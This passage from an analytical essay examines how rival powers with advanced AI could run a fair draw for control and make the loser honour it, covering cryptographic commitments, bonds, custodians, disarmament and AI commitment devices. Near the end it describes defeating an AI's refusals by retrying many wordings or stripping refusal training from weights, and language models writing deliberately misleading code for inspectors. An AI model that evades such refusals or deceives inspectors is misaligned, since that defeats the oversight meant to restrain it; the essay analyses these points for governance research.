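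Other methods look safer for now. The NSA still accepts RSA, whose security depends on factoring being hard, and SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes this as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. Blum's protocol and delay functions like Rivest's also depend on factoring being hard, and anyone who can factor the number a delay function uses can skip the delay. Hash functions also seem unaffected, because Anthropic and OpenAI rule out any effect on NIST's post-quantum standards, one of which is built entirely from hash functions.

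| Method | What a secret mathematical advance would have to break | Public evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers sealed with a hash function | The hash function | No sign of weakness |
| Blum's protocol, Rivest-style delays | Factoring | RSA still accepted |
| drand, Ethereum | The BLS12-381 curve | Probably weakened, if Valsorda is right |
| Entangled photons | Nothing, for the unpredictability of the measurements | Not affected |

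Anthropic had also published a result on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum standards. According to SMBlog, the result is academically interesting but of little practical use to an attacker. None of the draws described here depend on it.

The year's most famous result in this area matters even less for a draw. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (Fortnow and Gasarch 2026, in *Computational Complexity*). The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*).

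An attacker could in principle write the search for a sealed number as a 3-SAT puzzle, but for a standard hash function the puzzle would have tens of thousands of variables. With 50,000 variables, the square root of the logarithm is only about 3.3, so the new algorithm's exponent is still about 15,000, ignoring constants. Trying every possible 256-bit secret is already infeasible, and its exponent is only 177, so the new algorithm would be vastly slower.

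The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. This is the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. A practical method for solving all such problems would make sealed numbers insecure. *On the Computational Complexity of Coin Flipping* shows that a coin toss conducted purely through messages can keep a cheater's chance of winning below about 75% only if some of these problems are hard. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't establish that any particular hash function is safe.

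The refutation does show how suddenly AI can overturn an assumption that specialists have relied on for years. Such a discovery may also not become public. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the people who know which cryptography is weak are sworn to secrecy. The research doesn't have to be expensive. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on an earlier search that found cryptographic weaknesses, a negligible sum for a state.

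Rivals can reduce the danger by combining several methods. They could add four numbers: two sealed with different hash functions, one from a beacon and one from a physical draw. The total is random as long as at least one of the numbers is random and nobody can adjust the others after learning it. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) draws a similar lesson for cryptography in general, that being able to replace an algorithm quickly now matters more than trusting any single one.

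A sealed number is also easier to protect than most secrets, because it has to stay secret only until the parties open it, perhaps an hour later. An attack that takes a month is useless. SMBlog notes that the NSA, by comparison, has information it wants to protect for 75 years or more. The records of the draw have to last longer than the sealed numbers, because a loser who could later forge signatures could produce a false transcript or claim that somebody had forged the real one. The parties should therefore leave copies with many outsiders on the day of the draw.

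These steps don't help if a rival's AI breaks into the computer that holds a party's number. If A reads B's 58 before sealing its own number, A can pick any even number and win. Blum assumed that each party had its own source of true randomness. Against a powerful AI, the safest source may be dice rolled in a room with no electronics, with the result written down in pencil.

### Dice, capsules and a bowl

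The parties could hold the whole draw in that room. Each would bring its own die and roll it in full view, and A would win if the total were even. If B's die is fair, the draw is fair even if A's is loaded. Both dice come to rest in front of everyone, so nobody opens last, and no mathematical discovery can change the result.

Physical draws can also be unfair. In the American draft lottery of December 1969, officials drew capsules containing birth dates to set the order in which young men would be called up. They had loaded the capsules month by month and mixed them poorly. Men born in December got an average number of about 122, compared with 201 for January, and lower numbers were called up first. Coin tosses have a slight bias too. František Bartoš and colleagues recorded 350,757 tosses and found that the coin landed on the side it started on 50.8% of the time. The parties can remove that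 bias by having one toss the coin and the other call it in the air.

Powerful AI can produce convincing video of a physical draw that never took place, so each side would need its own people in the room, along with neutral witnesses whom outsiders trust. AI could also help a party build dice or a mixing machine with hidden controls. But a die is still much easier to inspect than the software and chips in a data centre, and each party has to be sure only of its own die.

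Losers have accepted draws when the stakes were fairly high. In January 2018, Virginia's election board settled a tied race by drawing one of two names from a bowl. The draw decided which party controlled the state's House of Delegates. The losing candidate conceded within a week, although she could have asked for another recount. However, she had no way of taking the seat by force.

### When the draw itself goes wrong

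In May 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of its Diversity Visa lottery after about 22,000 people had learned that they had won. The lottery gives people from countries with low rates of immigration to the United States a chance at permanent residence, and the law requires a random selection. Almost 15 million people had entered over 30 days, but because of a programming error, about 90% of those selected had applied in the first two days. The department held a new draw and published the results in July, and a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by people who wanted to keep their original places.

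The department was right that the first draw was unfair, even though the winners had done nothing wrong. They lost their places because a government and its courts could impose the decision. A rival that had won control of an AI would have much more power to resist, and would suspect that the loser had invented the fault.

The error was also unusually easy to see because the results covered tens of thousands of people. A draw between two parties produces only one result, which looks the same whether the draw was fair or rigged, so evidence of fairness has to come from the procedure.

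The parties can rehearse the draw in public. In 1,000 trial draws, a fair system will almost always give each side between 450 and 550 wins, and an error like the State Department's would show up immediately. Tipton's code would have passed this test because it did nothing on most days, so the parties also have to inspect the equipment and keep it sealed between the rehearsals and the draw. To prevent the loser from using objections to get a second draw, they should agree in writing on which faults would cancel the result and who decides, and bar any objection after the number is known that could have been made before. For faults that appear only afterwards, they need a short deadline and a test that doesn't depend on who won.

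### What a loser can still do with an honest result

If the parties do all this, the loser can't credibly say it was cheated. This can weaken the loser, because allies, engineers and soldiers who would have fought against a fraud may refuse to help overturn a result they can check for themselves. Blum designed his protocol so that an honest party could prove the other's cheating to a judge. When rivals have no judge, other states can use the same records to help decide whom to blame and whom to support.

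But even if losing this help cut B's chance of winning a fight from 50% to 30%, fighting would still be worth more to B than accepting the result, which gives it nothing. B would therefore fight even though it knew it had lost fairly.

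## What can be given up before the draw so that the loser cannot fight?

An honest draw leaves the loser as well armed as before, so the parties would have to give something up before either knows who will lose. One reader of Dai's paperclip and staple example suggested that both AIs hand over their power before tossing a coin they both trust. Somebody would then build a new AI that pursues only the winner's goal. The reader thought this solved the problem in general.

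It matters a great deal whether the parties disarm before or after the toss. Before the toss, a lottery that everyone honours is worth 0.1 more to each of the two equal parties than a fight, so each gains by giving up its weapons if that is a condition of taking part. After the toss, the loser's weapons are still worth 0.4 to it and it gets nothing for surrendering them, so someone would have to offer it something worth 0.4 to give them up willingly.

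The reader didn't say who would hold the power between the handover and the draw. The parties would need a custodian, a jointly trusted body or AI that holds their assets until the winner takes over. The reader also assumed that each AI would hand over everything it had. Rivals can't count on that, and they may not want to disarm completely, so they have reason to consider other precommitment devices. A precommitment device is anything a party does before the draw that removes its option of breaking the result or penalizes it for doing so.

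### Raising the price of rebellion, or removing the option

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest sort ways of making American promises of restraint credible into two classes. A party that promises to accept defeat in a lottery has a similar problem. A costly signal uses costs either to reveal what a party intends or to change what it will later want to do. A foreclosure guarantee makes the forbidden act impossible or very difficult, so a rival that trusts the guarantee doesn't need to trust the party's intentions.

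Some costly signals don't show that a party is restrained. An entry fee, for example, is a sunk cost, because the party pays it upfront and can't recover it whatever it does later. In Patell and Guest's model, sunk costs can't distinguish restrained states from aggressive ones, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an early war and will pay too.

The same thing can happen in a lottery. Suppose winning is worth 1 and two parties are equally strong, but only the first would honour a loss. Against an honest rival, the first expects 0.5 from entering. The second would fight if it lost, so it expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7. A fee of 0.2 reduces these values to 0.3 and 0.5. Either party would get 0.4 by fighting at the outset, so the fee deters only the honest one. The 5-franc fee in the laboratory experiment may have worked better because the same partners kept meeting.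 A fee can also help when parties differ in how much a fight would hurt them, since those it would hurt most gain the most from a draw.

A cost deters a loser only if it depends on what the loser does after losing. A damaged reputation is such a cost, but it may not deter a state that is about to control the future, and its voters may not mind if it breaks its word to an adversary. Patell and Guest see more promise in what they call reducible costs, which a party incurs in advance and recovers if it keeps its word.

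They warn that power and intentions can both change. If AI makes a country vastly richer, a penalty that looks enormous today may become trivial. Leaders also get replaced, and their aims may change once overwhelming power is within reach. This could matter for the loser as well as the winner, because a government that had just lost a draw for control of the future might soon lose office, and its successor might feel no duty to honour the result.

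### Bonds and hostages

A bond is something valuable that a party deposits and forfeits if it breaks the agreement. In the running example, the bond must be worth at least the 0.4 of the prize that the loser expects from a fight. Neither party knows who will lose, so both must deposit that much, for a total of at least 0.8.

The contestants may not own enough to post such a bond. In Forethought's example of the United States and China, each power holds 10 units of resources before the contest, and the winner ends up with 10,000. A bond worth 0.4 of the winner's total would be 4,000 units, or 400 times what each power has beforehand. The essay notes the same obstacle for private deals about future wealth, because nobody can deposit wealth they don't have yet.

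The bond must also be kept where a successful rebel can't reach it. If a winning rebel can take its bond back, it loses the bond only when it loses the fight. At even odds that happens half the time, so the bond has to be worth 0.8 of the prize instead of 0.4. In general, deterring a rebel with a chance *p* of winning takes a recoverable bond of 0.8*p*/(1 − *p*). At 70% this is almost 1.9 times the prize, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 1.

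Guaranteeing the loser a minimum share of the prize, or floor, reduces the required bond by the size of that share. If the loser keeps 0.25 of the prize, it gains only 0.15 by fighting instead of 0.4, so a bond of 0.15 is enough. Parties that can't raise 0.4 could deposit what they have and make up the difference with a floor.

The custodian can also return the loser's bond in stages as the winner takes control. A loser with no floor needs a bond of 0.4 when its chance of winning a fight is 50%, 0.24 when that chance falls to 30%, and 0.08 at 10%.

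If the winner has promised the loser a floor, it must post a bond too, and the stronger it is, the more it can expect to gain by attacking. A winner that keeps 0.6 and has a 90% chance of winning a fight expects 0.72 from attacking, so its bond must be worth at least 0.12. If it could take the loser's 0.4 without resistance, the bond would have to be worth 0.4. Returning the bond on a fixed date would be risky, because the winner could wait to get it back and then attack.

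A hostage is a bond that its owner treasures but that is of little use to anyone else, so the holder has less reason to keep it dishonestly. Patell and Guest mention that prized historical artefacts would not become more abundant in a world with powerful AI. A government might value its national treasures very highly, but probably not as much as it values 40% of the future.

### Chips are easier to lock up than weights

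The most important assets to put in escrow, meaning in the hands of a third-party custodian, are computing power and model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the AI. Because weights are a file, a party can give the custodian a copy to pass on to the winner and still have the weights itself, unless it deletes every other copy, which it can't easily prove. A party that hands over its chips no longer has them.

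A state could house many of its chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests this as a deposit that the owner could leave in place indefinitely, since it could still use the chips. This arrangement would suit a lottery winner that had promised the loser a guaranteed minimum.

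The owner might send its forces to take the chips back. If the host can destroy the chips as soon as it sees an attack begin, the rebel has to overpower its rival and the host at the same time. Suppose the host destroys them in half the cases where the rebel would otherwise recover its deposit. At even odds, the necessary bond falls from 0.8 to about 0.53. But the host would need the courage to destroy them, and a winner that had grown very powerful could threaten the host beforehand.

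### Disarming in steps

Neither party wants to disarm first. If one gives up some of its weapons while the other keeps its own, the other prefers attacking to accepting the lottery once its chance of winning exceeds 62.5%.

Suppose each party starts with 10 units of strength and its chance of winning a fight equals its share of their combined strength. If A destroys 4 of its units, B has 10 of the remaining 16, or 62.5%, which is the largest share it can have without attacking. If A destroys 5, B has two thirds and attacks. So neither party can safely fall more than 40% below the other. If they disarm in matched steps of 40%, each has 6 units after the first round and 3.6 after the second, and both fall below 1% of their original strength after ten rounds.

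The steps have to be much smaller if there is an advantage in striking first. If surprise adds 10 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning, a party will strike once its chance without surprise reaches 52.5%. Each step can then be no larger than about 9.5%, and getting below 1% takes 47 rounds. Both sides need time after each round to check what the other has done. AI progress could also upset the balance of power during a slow handover, and Powell found that rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war.

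Larger steps are safe if the parties give their weapons to a custodian that can use them. Suppose A hands over all 10 units to a custodian that will defend the victim of any attack. B still faces 10 units, so its chance of winning is still 50% and it has no new reason to strike. But the custodian ends up stronger than either party.

### Locks with several keys

To make it harder for anyone to misuse what they have handed over, the parties could encrypt the weights, or fit locks to weapons and data centres, and split each key so that several holders have to act together to open anything. The trustees in the sealed-number draw worked in the same way.

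Suppose the lock has eleven key holders, three from A, three from B and five neutral, and any six can open it. After the draw, the winner's three holders and the five neutral ones make eight, so the loser's holders can't block the winner even if two neutral holders also refuse. Before the draw, a party that wanted to open the lock early would need to win over three neutral holders. Requiring seven keys would raise this to four, but the winner would then be locked out if two neutral holders refused along with the loser's.

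Permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, are a partial precedent. Patell and Guest see them as support for the idea that states can credibly lock weapons. But these locks only restrain individuals. The military as a whole can still fire, and a rival would want a lock that the weapon's owner couldn't remove.

Split keys don't restrict copies of the weights made before encryption. They also stop working once the holders have decrypted the weights for the winner, so they can't protect the loser's floor afterwards. Software barriers alone are weak. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled broke into a hardened simulated network without human help in every completed run of a test.

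Limits built into the chips would be sturdier. Researchers have proposed hardware that would stop an AI from having certain dangerous abilities, but in 2025 they thought the technology might take several years to develop.

### Who guards the custodian?

Besides storing things, a custodian can enforce an agreement. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could jointly build an impartial military, controlled by AI systems that are bound to uphold their agreement and strong enough to deter either country from breaking it.

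The parties could give the custodian some of their own strength. Suppose two parties each start with strength 1, keep a fraction *r* of it, and give the rest to the custodian, which sides with the winner after the draw. The loser then has *r* out of a total of 2, so its chance of winning a fight is *r*/2 and it needs a floor of 0.4*r*. If each party hands over half its strength, the loser's chance falls to 25% and a floor of 0.2 is enough.

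But the custodian is now worth capturing. A loser that took it over would have everything except what the winner had kept, and its chance of winning would rise to 1 − *r*/2. We assume the loser forfeits its floor if the attempt fails.

| Strength each party keeps | Loser's chance in a fight | Floor the loser needs | Chance of success above which trying to capture the custodian pays |
|---|---|---|---|
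| 100% | 50% | 0.4 | No custodian to capture |
| 50% | 25% | 0.2 | 33% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.08 | 11% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.02 | 3% |

The more the parties hand over, the less they have to guarantee the loser, but the more tempting a target the custodian becomes. Setting the loser's guaranteed floor above the minimum helps. If each party keeps 20% of its strength and the loser has a floor of 0.2, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 28%.

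Forethought recognises that this danger has always ruled out a world police force, because control of a body that powerful would be the biggest prize in politics. Forethought is more hopeful about an enforcer run by AI, since both sides would design the AI's motivations together and could, in principle, make them tamper-proof and easy to verify.

That is a lot to ask of current technology. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can give an AI a particular goal by adjusting its weights by hand, or predict with any certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is unusually pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, but an enforcer that holds most of the world's military power needs to satisfy pessimists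 too. Human staff could take bribes or give in to threats, but the parties at least have long experience of guarding against both.

The parties can make the custodian less attractive to capture. They could keep custody short, but a custodian that dissolves as soon as the winner takes over can't make the winner honor the floor. They could divide the assets among several bodies in different countries, so that a rebel would have to capture most of those bodies. They could also give the custodian the power to destroy the assets but not to use them. A captor would then gain little, but the custodian couldn't defend a party that had disarmed, and the handover would have to go back to small steps.

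### Merging

Rivals could make a fight more damaging to themselves by becoming dependent on each other. Forethought compares this to the early members of what became the European Union, which gradually merged functions such as trade policy and competition rules, partly to make war between them less thinkable. If two AI powers shared their chip factories and electricity supplies, a loser that went to war would damage things it needed itself. It would accept the result if that damage came to at least 40% of the prize's value. But the loser could also sabotage or switch off the shared systems, and the European countries took decades to merge their functions.

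Rivals that have not yet built separate AIs have the simpler option of building one together. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, whose proposal Forethought cites, want the major powers to do this with frontier AI. The loser of a draw over the shared AI would have no equally powerful AI to contest the result with, unless it had secretly built another.

The AIs could also merge, as Dai proposed in 2008, into one successor that follows the goals chosen by coin toss. This would leave no separate loser to rebel. Merging requires each side to identify its AI's goals well enough to write them into the successor, which is hard when those goals are spread through a neural network that nobody fully understands.

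Dai later pointed out another obstacle in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut it down or change how it works. Such an AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that is not corrigible, or that is corrigible in a different way. If A's staff could still modify the joint AI between the handover and the draw, B would have handed its weapons to something that A controls. If both sides had to approve every change, either could block an urgent repair. If nobody could change it, any mistake in its design would be permanent.

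### What the loser could safely keep

A loser that gives up everything is at the winner's mercy, and its fear of this is a reason to fight. In the earlier example, a loser that expected the winner to take 0.3 worth of its own goods would accept defeat only if fighting would do it at least 0.7 worth of harm. If it could protect those goods, 0.4 would be enough.

One option might be to rely on active shields, an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler. These weapons work only in response to an attack, so they can't be used for a first strike. A loser that kept them could defend itself but not overturn the draw. This would reassure the winner only if the shields made up most of the loser's arsenal and the winner could be sure that the loser had not removed the shields' constraints or built other weapons without them.

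The shields also have to recognise an attack. The loser might fake one to unlock its weapons, and the winner might hide a real one to keep them locked. Each side would argue for whatever test it secretly knew how to fool. A simpler rule, such as disabling any missile that enters the rival's airspace, would be easier to agree on because it depends only on the missile's location. But it wouldn't stop a cyberattack, which may be the loser's best option.

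Under automatic degradation, the weapons function normally, but a first strike triggers a mechanism that locks or destroys some of the attacker's own assets, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. In effect, these assets are a bond that stays in the party's possession. The nuclear agreement with Iran had a comparable rule for sanctions. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

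False alarms are a serious risk with this kind of mechanism. A 1% chance of misfiring each year would mean an 18% chance of misfiring at least once in 20 years. A rival might also trigger it deliberately by forging evidence of an attack, then strike while the data centres were down. Locking the assets for a limited time would do less damage than destroying them, but it would be a weaker deterrent. As with the shields, a party could evade the mechanism by building new systems without it.

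### What a party could still hide

Hidden weapons and chips undermine almost all of these devices, and they matter more as the parties disarm. Suppose A and B each declare 10 units of strength, and A hides another 3. A has a 57% chance of winning a fight, which is not enough to make it attack. If both sides then destroy 8 of their declared units, A has 5 units left and B has 2. A's chance rises to 71%, and it attacks before the draw.

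If the parties give those 16 units to a custodian that will defend the agreement, A's secret reserve is less dangerous but still matters. If A loses the draw, it has 5 units against 18, so it has a 22% chance of winning a fight, and fighting is worth about 0.17 to it. The floor of 0.08, which would have deterred a loser with a 10% chance of winning, is therefore too low to deter A.

Even imperfect inspections can discourage A from hiding a reserve. The reserve helps A only if A loses the draw, so before the draw, hiding it is worth about 0.047 to A. If A would lose both the reserve and a bond of 0.2 when inspectors found it, A would gain on average from hiding it only if they had less than a 19% chance of finding it.

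Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding large stocks of chips. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips by studying supply chains and electricity use, and the treaty would also provide for surprise inspections and protect whistleblowers. The proposal relies on chips being expensive and specialised, on a few companies controlling their supply, and on frontier AI needing thousands of chips.

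Smaller stocks of chips would be harder to find. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². A hundred of Nvidia's B200 chips running at half their top speed could reach the upper limit in about seven weeks. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount of computing.

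Their treaty is also meant to stop countries from training more dangerous AI, but it would let them keep using the AI they already have. In a lottery, the loser's existing AI may be dangerous enough to fight the result. Running a hidden copy of it takes no training, so the parties would need to monitor what every large group of chips runs, as well as what it trains.

A copy of the weights that nobody is running gives off no heat and uses no electricity, so neither can reveal it. *Demonstrating Restraint* separates two things a rival would need to know: that the AI systems it has been shown are harmless, and that there are no others. The second is especially hard to establish and might require intrusive tracking of computing power across a whole country. Showing that a system is harmless is difficult too, because anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous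 requests, and could do so within days of an inspection.

The parties also can't hand over what their engineers know, so a loser that has given up its chips and weights can start again. The handover may only delay it. That delay could be enough if the loser would need two years to rebuild and the winner could secure its position in six months, but not if the loser had kept a copy of its weights and could get new chips within weeks.

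## Can the parties' own AIs be built to honour a lost draw?

A loser with a hidden copy of its AI can still fight, even if it has handed over everything else. The copy would be much less dangerous if the AI refused to contest a fair result. Rivals could then keep more of their chips and weapons, as long as each could tell that the other's AI would refuse.

Suppose two equal parties, A and B, each rely on an AI that either honours a lost draw or fights it. Their expected payoffs before a fair toss are as follows, with A's first.

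| | B honours losses | B fights after losing |
|---|---|---|
| **A honours losses** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.7 |
| **A fights after losing** | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If A alone honours losses, it gets nothing when it loses and has to fight when it wins, so it expects ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. B expects 0.7, like the party in the entry-fee example that would fight if it lost. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each party gains 0.2 by breaking the draw, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both honour it than if both break it.

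### Is it rational to honour a loss?

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it can be rational to keep such a bargain. He distinguished a straightforward maximiser, which does whatever is best for it at each moment, from a constrained maximiser, which keeps agreements that benefit everyone as long as it expects its partners to keep them too. Others will make deals with a constrained maximiser that they would refuse to make with a straightforward one, so Gauthier concluded that a rational agent would choose to become a constrained maximiser.

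He assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not perfectly. In the running example, suppose B honours losses and will hold a draw only if A passes an inspection. Otherwise they fight, and each expects 0.4. An honest A that passes with probability *a* expects 0.4 + 0.1*a*, while a dishonest A that passes with probability *b* expects 0.4 + 0.3*b*. A does better by being honest only if *a* is more than three times *b*, so an inspection that passes every honest party must also catch more than two thirds of the dishonest ones. B should agree to a draw only if it is at least two-thirds sure that A is honest, because it expects 0.5 from a draw with an honest rival and 0.2 from a draw with a dishonest one.

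Gauthier later narrowed his view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he held that an agent should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made the commitment. Two farmers who promise to help with each other's harvests pass this test, because the one who works second has already had help. The loser of a draw seems to fail the test, since it ends up with 0 and could have expected 0.4 by refusing to sign.

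Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), offers a firmer basis for honouring a lost draw. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what it will want later and rejects any plan it would abandon, so it would skip the draw and settle for 0.4. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because that was the plan. The rival has to see that the party is resolute and that the same agent will still be in charge after the draw, because a new government or an AI trained afterwards would never have adopted the plan.

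Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids that problem in principle. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats a decision as the output of a calculation that others may also have run to predict the agent. It gives similar answers when the agent chooses a whole policy in advance.

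The usual test case is the counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov devised in 2009. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and paying now gets you nothing. An updateless agent pays, because a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average.

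A lost draw has the same structure as Nesov's problem. A loser that honours the draw gives up 0.4. Had it won, its reputation for honouring losses would have gained it 0.6, because its rival would otherwise have refused the draw and fought. The policy is therefore worth ½ × 0.6 − ½ × 0.4 = 0.1 on average. But Nesov assumes a reliable predictor, whereas a rival has to work out how the other party's AI makes decisions. If the rival would have signed anyway, the updateless agent has no reason to honour the loss.

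Many philosophers reply that the best disposition to have can require an irrational act. In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a robber threatens to kill a man's family unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug even though what he does under its influence is irrational. On this view, a party may have excellent reasons to build an AI that honours a lost draw, but honouring it will still be irrational when the time comes.

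Both sides of this debate would largely agree before the draw that a party should build an AI that will honour a loss, as long as rivals can recognise that it will. But a loser that agrees with Parfit will want to retrain its AI once the draw is over.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which the parties can see each other's decision-making completely. Each party submits a program that reads the other's code before acting. For a draw, the program could be: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold the draw and honour the result. Otherwise, fight." If both parties submit this program, each gets 0.5. A party that submits a different one triggers a fight and gets 0.4, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

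Comparing text is fragile, because renaming one variable would start a war. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a more flexible program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that two copies of this program will both find the proof if they can search through long enough ones, even though each copy's decision depends on the other's. Nobody can exploit the program, because it never cooperates without a valid proof that the other side will too.

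Real rivals would see only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the benefit disappears if each player can change what its program does without changing what its opponent observes. The only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, so here both parties break. In the inspection example, this condition holds when *a* equals *b*.

They also ran simulations with eight programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. They measured transparency as the share of a player's uncertainty about its opponent's program that a signal removed. When programs needed to be 80% confident before cooperating, full cooperation was impossible at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached it at 0.48. Programs that needed certainty cooperated fully only at complete transparency. These thresholds depend on the payoffs and the eight programs, but the abrupt change suggests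 that a small loss of transparency could end cooperation.

Programs used to be bad at reading each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the top three entries ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Language models read code much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

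If the errors were equally common in both directions, 88% accuracy would easily meet the three-to-one condition for a draw. But nobody had written those programs to fool an inspector. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to use deception where it helped, and these agents wrote misleading code, though it didn't earn them much more than their opponents earned. Newer models are probably better at both reading code and disguising it.

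Glass had players write their strategies in plain language rather than code. One player read the other's strategy and could then share a sum of money or keep it all. A language model decided what each strategy required, and two other models agreed with it on at least 96% of decisions. Of nine strategies, the best was to share with anyone who would share in return. The worst was to keep everything, even though keeping the money pays more in each decision considered separately. Glass therefore argues that visible strategies reward functional decision theory over reasoning that considers only what each act causes.

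Cooperation required less sacrifice for the same benefit in that game than it would in a lottery. Receiving one share made up for giving about five. In the lottery, a party that honours losses gives up 0.2, measured before the draw, and gains 0.3 from having a rival that honours them, a ratio of only 1.5. Glass's judge also always carried out the strategy a player had written, but a rival's AI might have an admirable document describing its behaviour and still behave differently.

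### Making a commitment visible

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways powerful AIs might convince each other that they will keep their promises.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | The AIs inspect each other's code or internal workings | Large neural networks are hard to interpret |
| Central arbitrator | A much more capable system judges whether each AI is sincere | It is expensive and may not understand them either |
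| Networks of trust | AIs that understand each other vouch for one another | It needs some trust to exist already |
| Automatic mechanisms | A simple device responds to a trigger | It can't handle complicated terms |
| Delegation | A party lets an agent with different incentives act for it | The agent may be just as opaque |
| Repetition and punishment | An AI keeps its word to protect future deals | It fails when one decision matters more than all later ones |

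She doubts that the first method suits AIs that developers train rather than design. Such systems may be as opaque as human brains and differ from each other much more than people do. More computing power may not solve this, since researchers have mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still can't explain most of what it does. Even an AI that had redesigned itself to be readable could first have set up something elsewhere, such as a hidden copy with different instructions.

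Leskelä also points out that an agent's decision theory doesn't make its promises believable, because others still need evidence that it has that theory. Its past behaviour is weak evidence, because an AI that plans far ahead would be honest while little was at stake, even if it meant to break its promise in a single draw for control of the future, where the stakes are highest.

She thinks AIs might eventually redesign themselves to be more transparent, after an early period of being very capable but bad at making commitments. That timing is awkward for a lottery, because rivals have the most to gain from a settlement early on, while their chances are still about even.

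### An AI that refuses to help its own side

A developer can also try to train its AI to refuse certain orders. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes that the United States write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. The government could support this with public procedures for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removed the rule, and tight limits on who could use versions of the AI without it. Parties to a lottery could add a rule against helping anyone overturn the draw.

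Such a rule could help even if it sometimes failed. Suppose a loser has a 50% chance of winning a fight with its AI's help and a 10% chance without it, and that winning the fight is worth 0.8 to the loser. Fighting is then worth 0.4 with the AI's help and 0.08 without it. If the AI has a 90% chance of refusing, fighting is worth 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.112. A guaranteed share of 0.112 would then be enough to satisfy the loser, compared with 0.4 if the AI always obeyed.

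But the loser can ask more than once. If an AI refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of getting help at least once. The loser could also divide an attack into tasks that look harmless. Patell and Guest note that an AI that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, and that forbidding all such research would also prevent much useful work.

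Anthropic already has a related rule for its Claude models. The constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or societal control, even at Anthropic's request. People who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse, as a soldier or an official might. The constitution's tests of legitimacy include whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether those seeking it act openly.

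An AI following these principles might refuse to help either the loser or the winner. A loser that used force against a draw it had agreed to would probably fail the test of fair process, and a winner that took permanent, unchecked control would fail the test of accountability. Parties that wanted their AIs to respect a draw would have to write that into the specification, and would probably have to limit what the winner could do.

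The constitution also leaves gaps that would worry a rival. It covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised military model could have other rules. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to take part in a seizure of power, but not to stop one. Because Claude's training may have given it mistaken values, Anthropic also asks it not to resist retraining, even if Anthropic itself is behaving very badly. This is a sensible precaution, but a developer could use retraining to remove the rule after losing a draw.

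### Can a rival check the rule?

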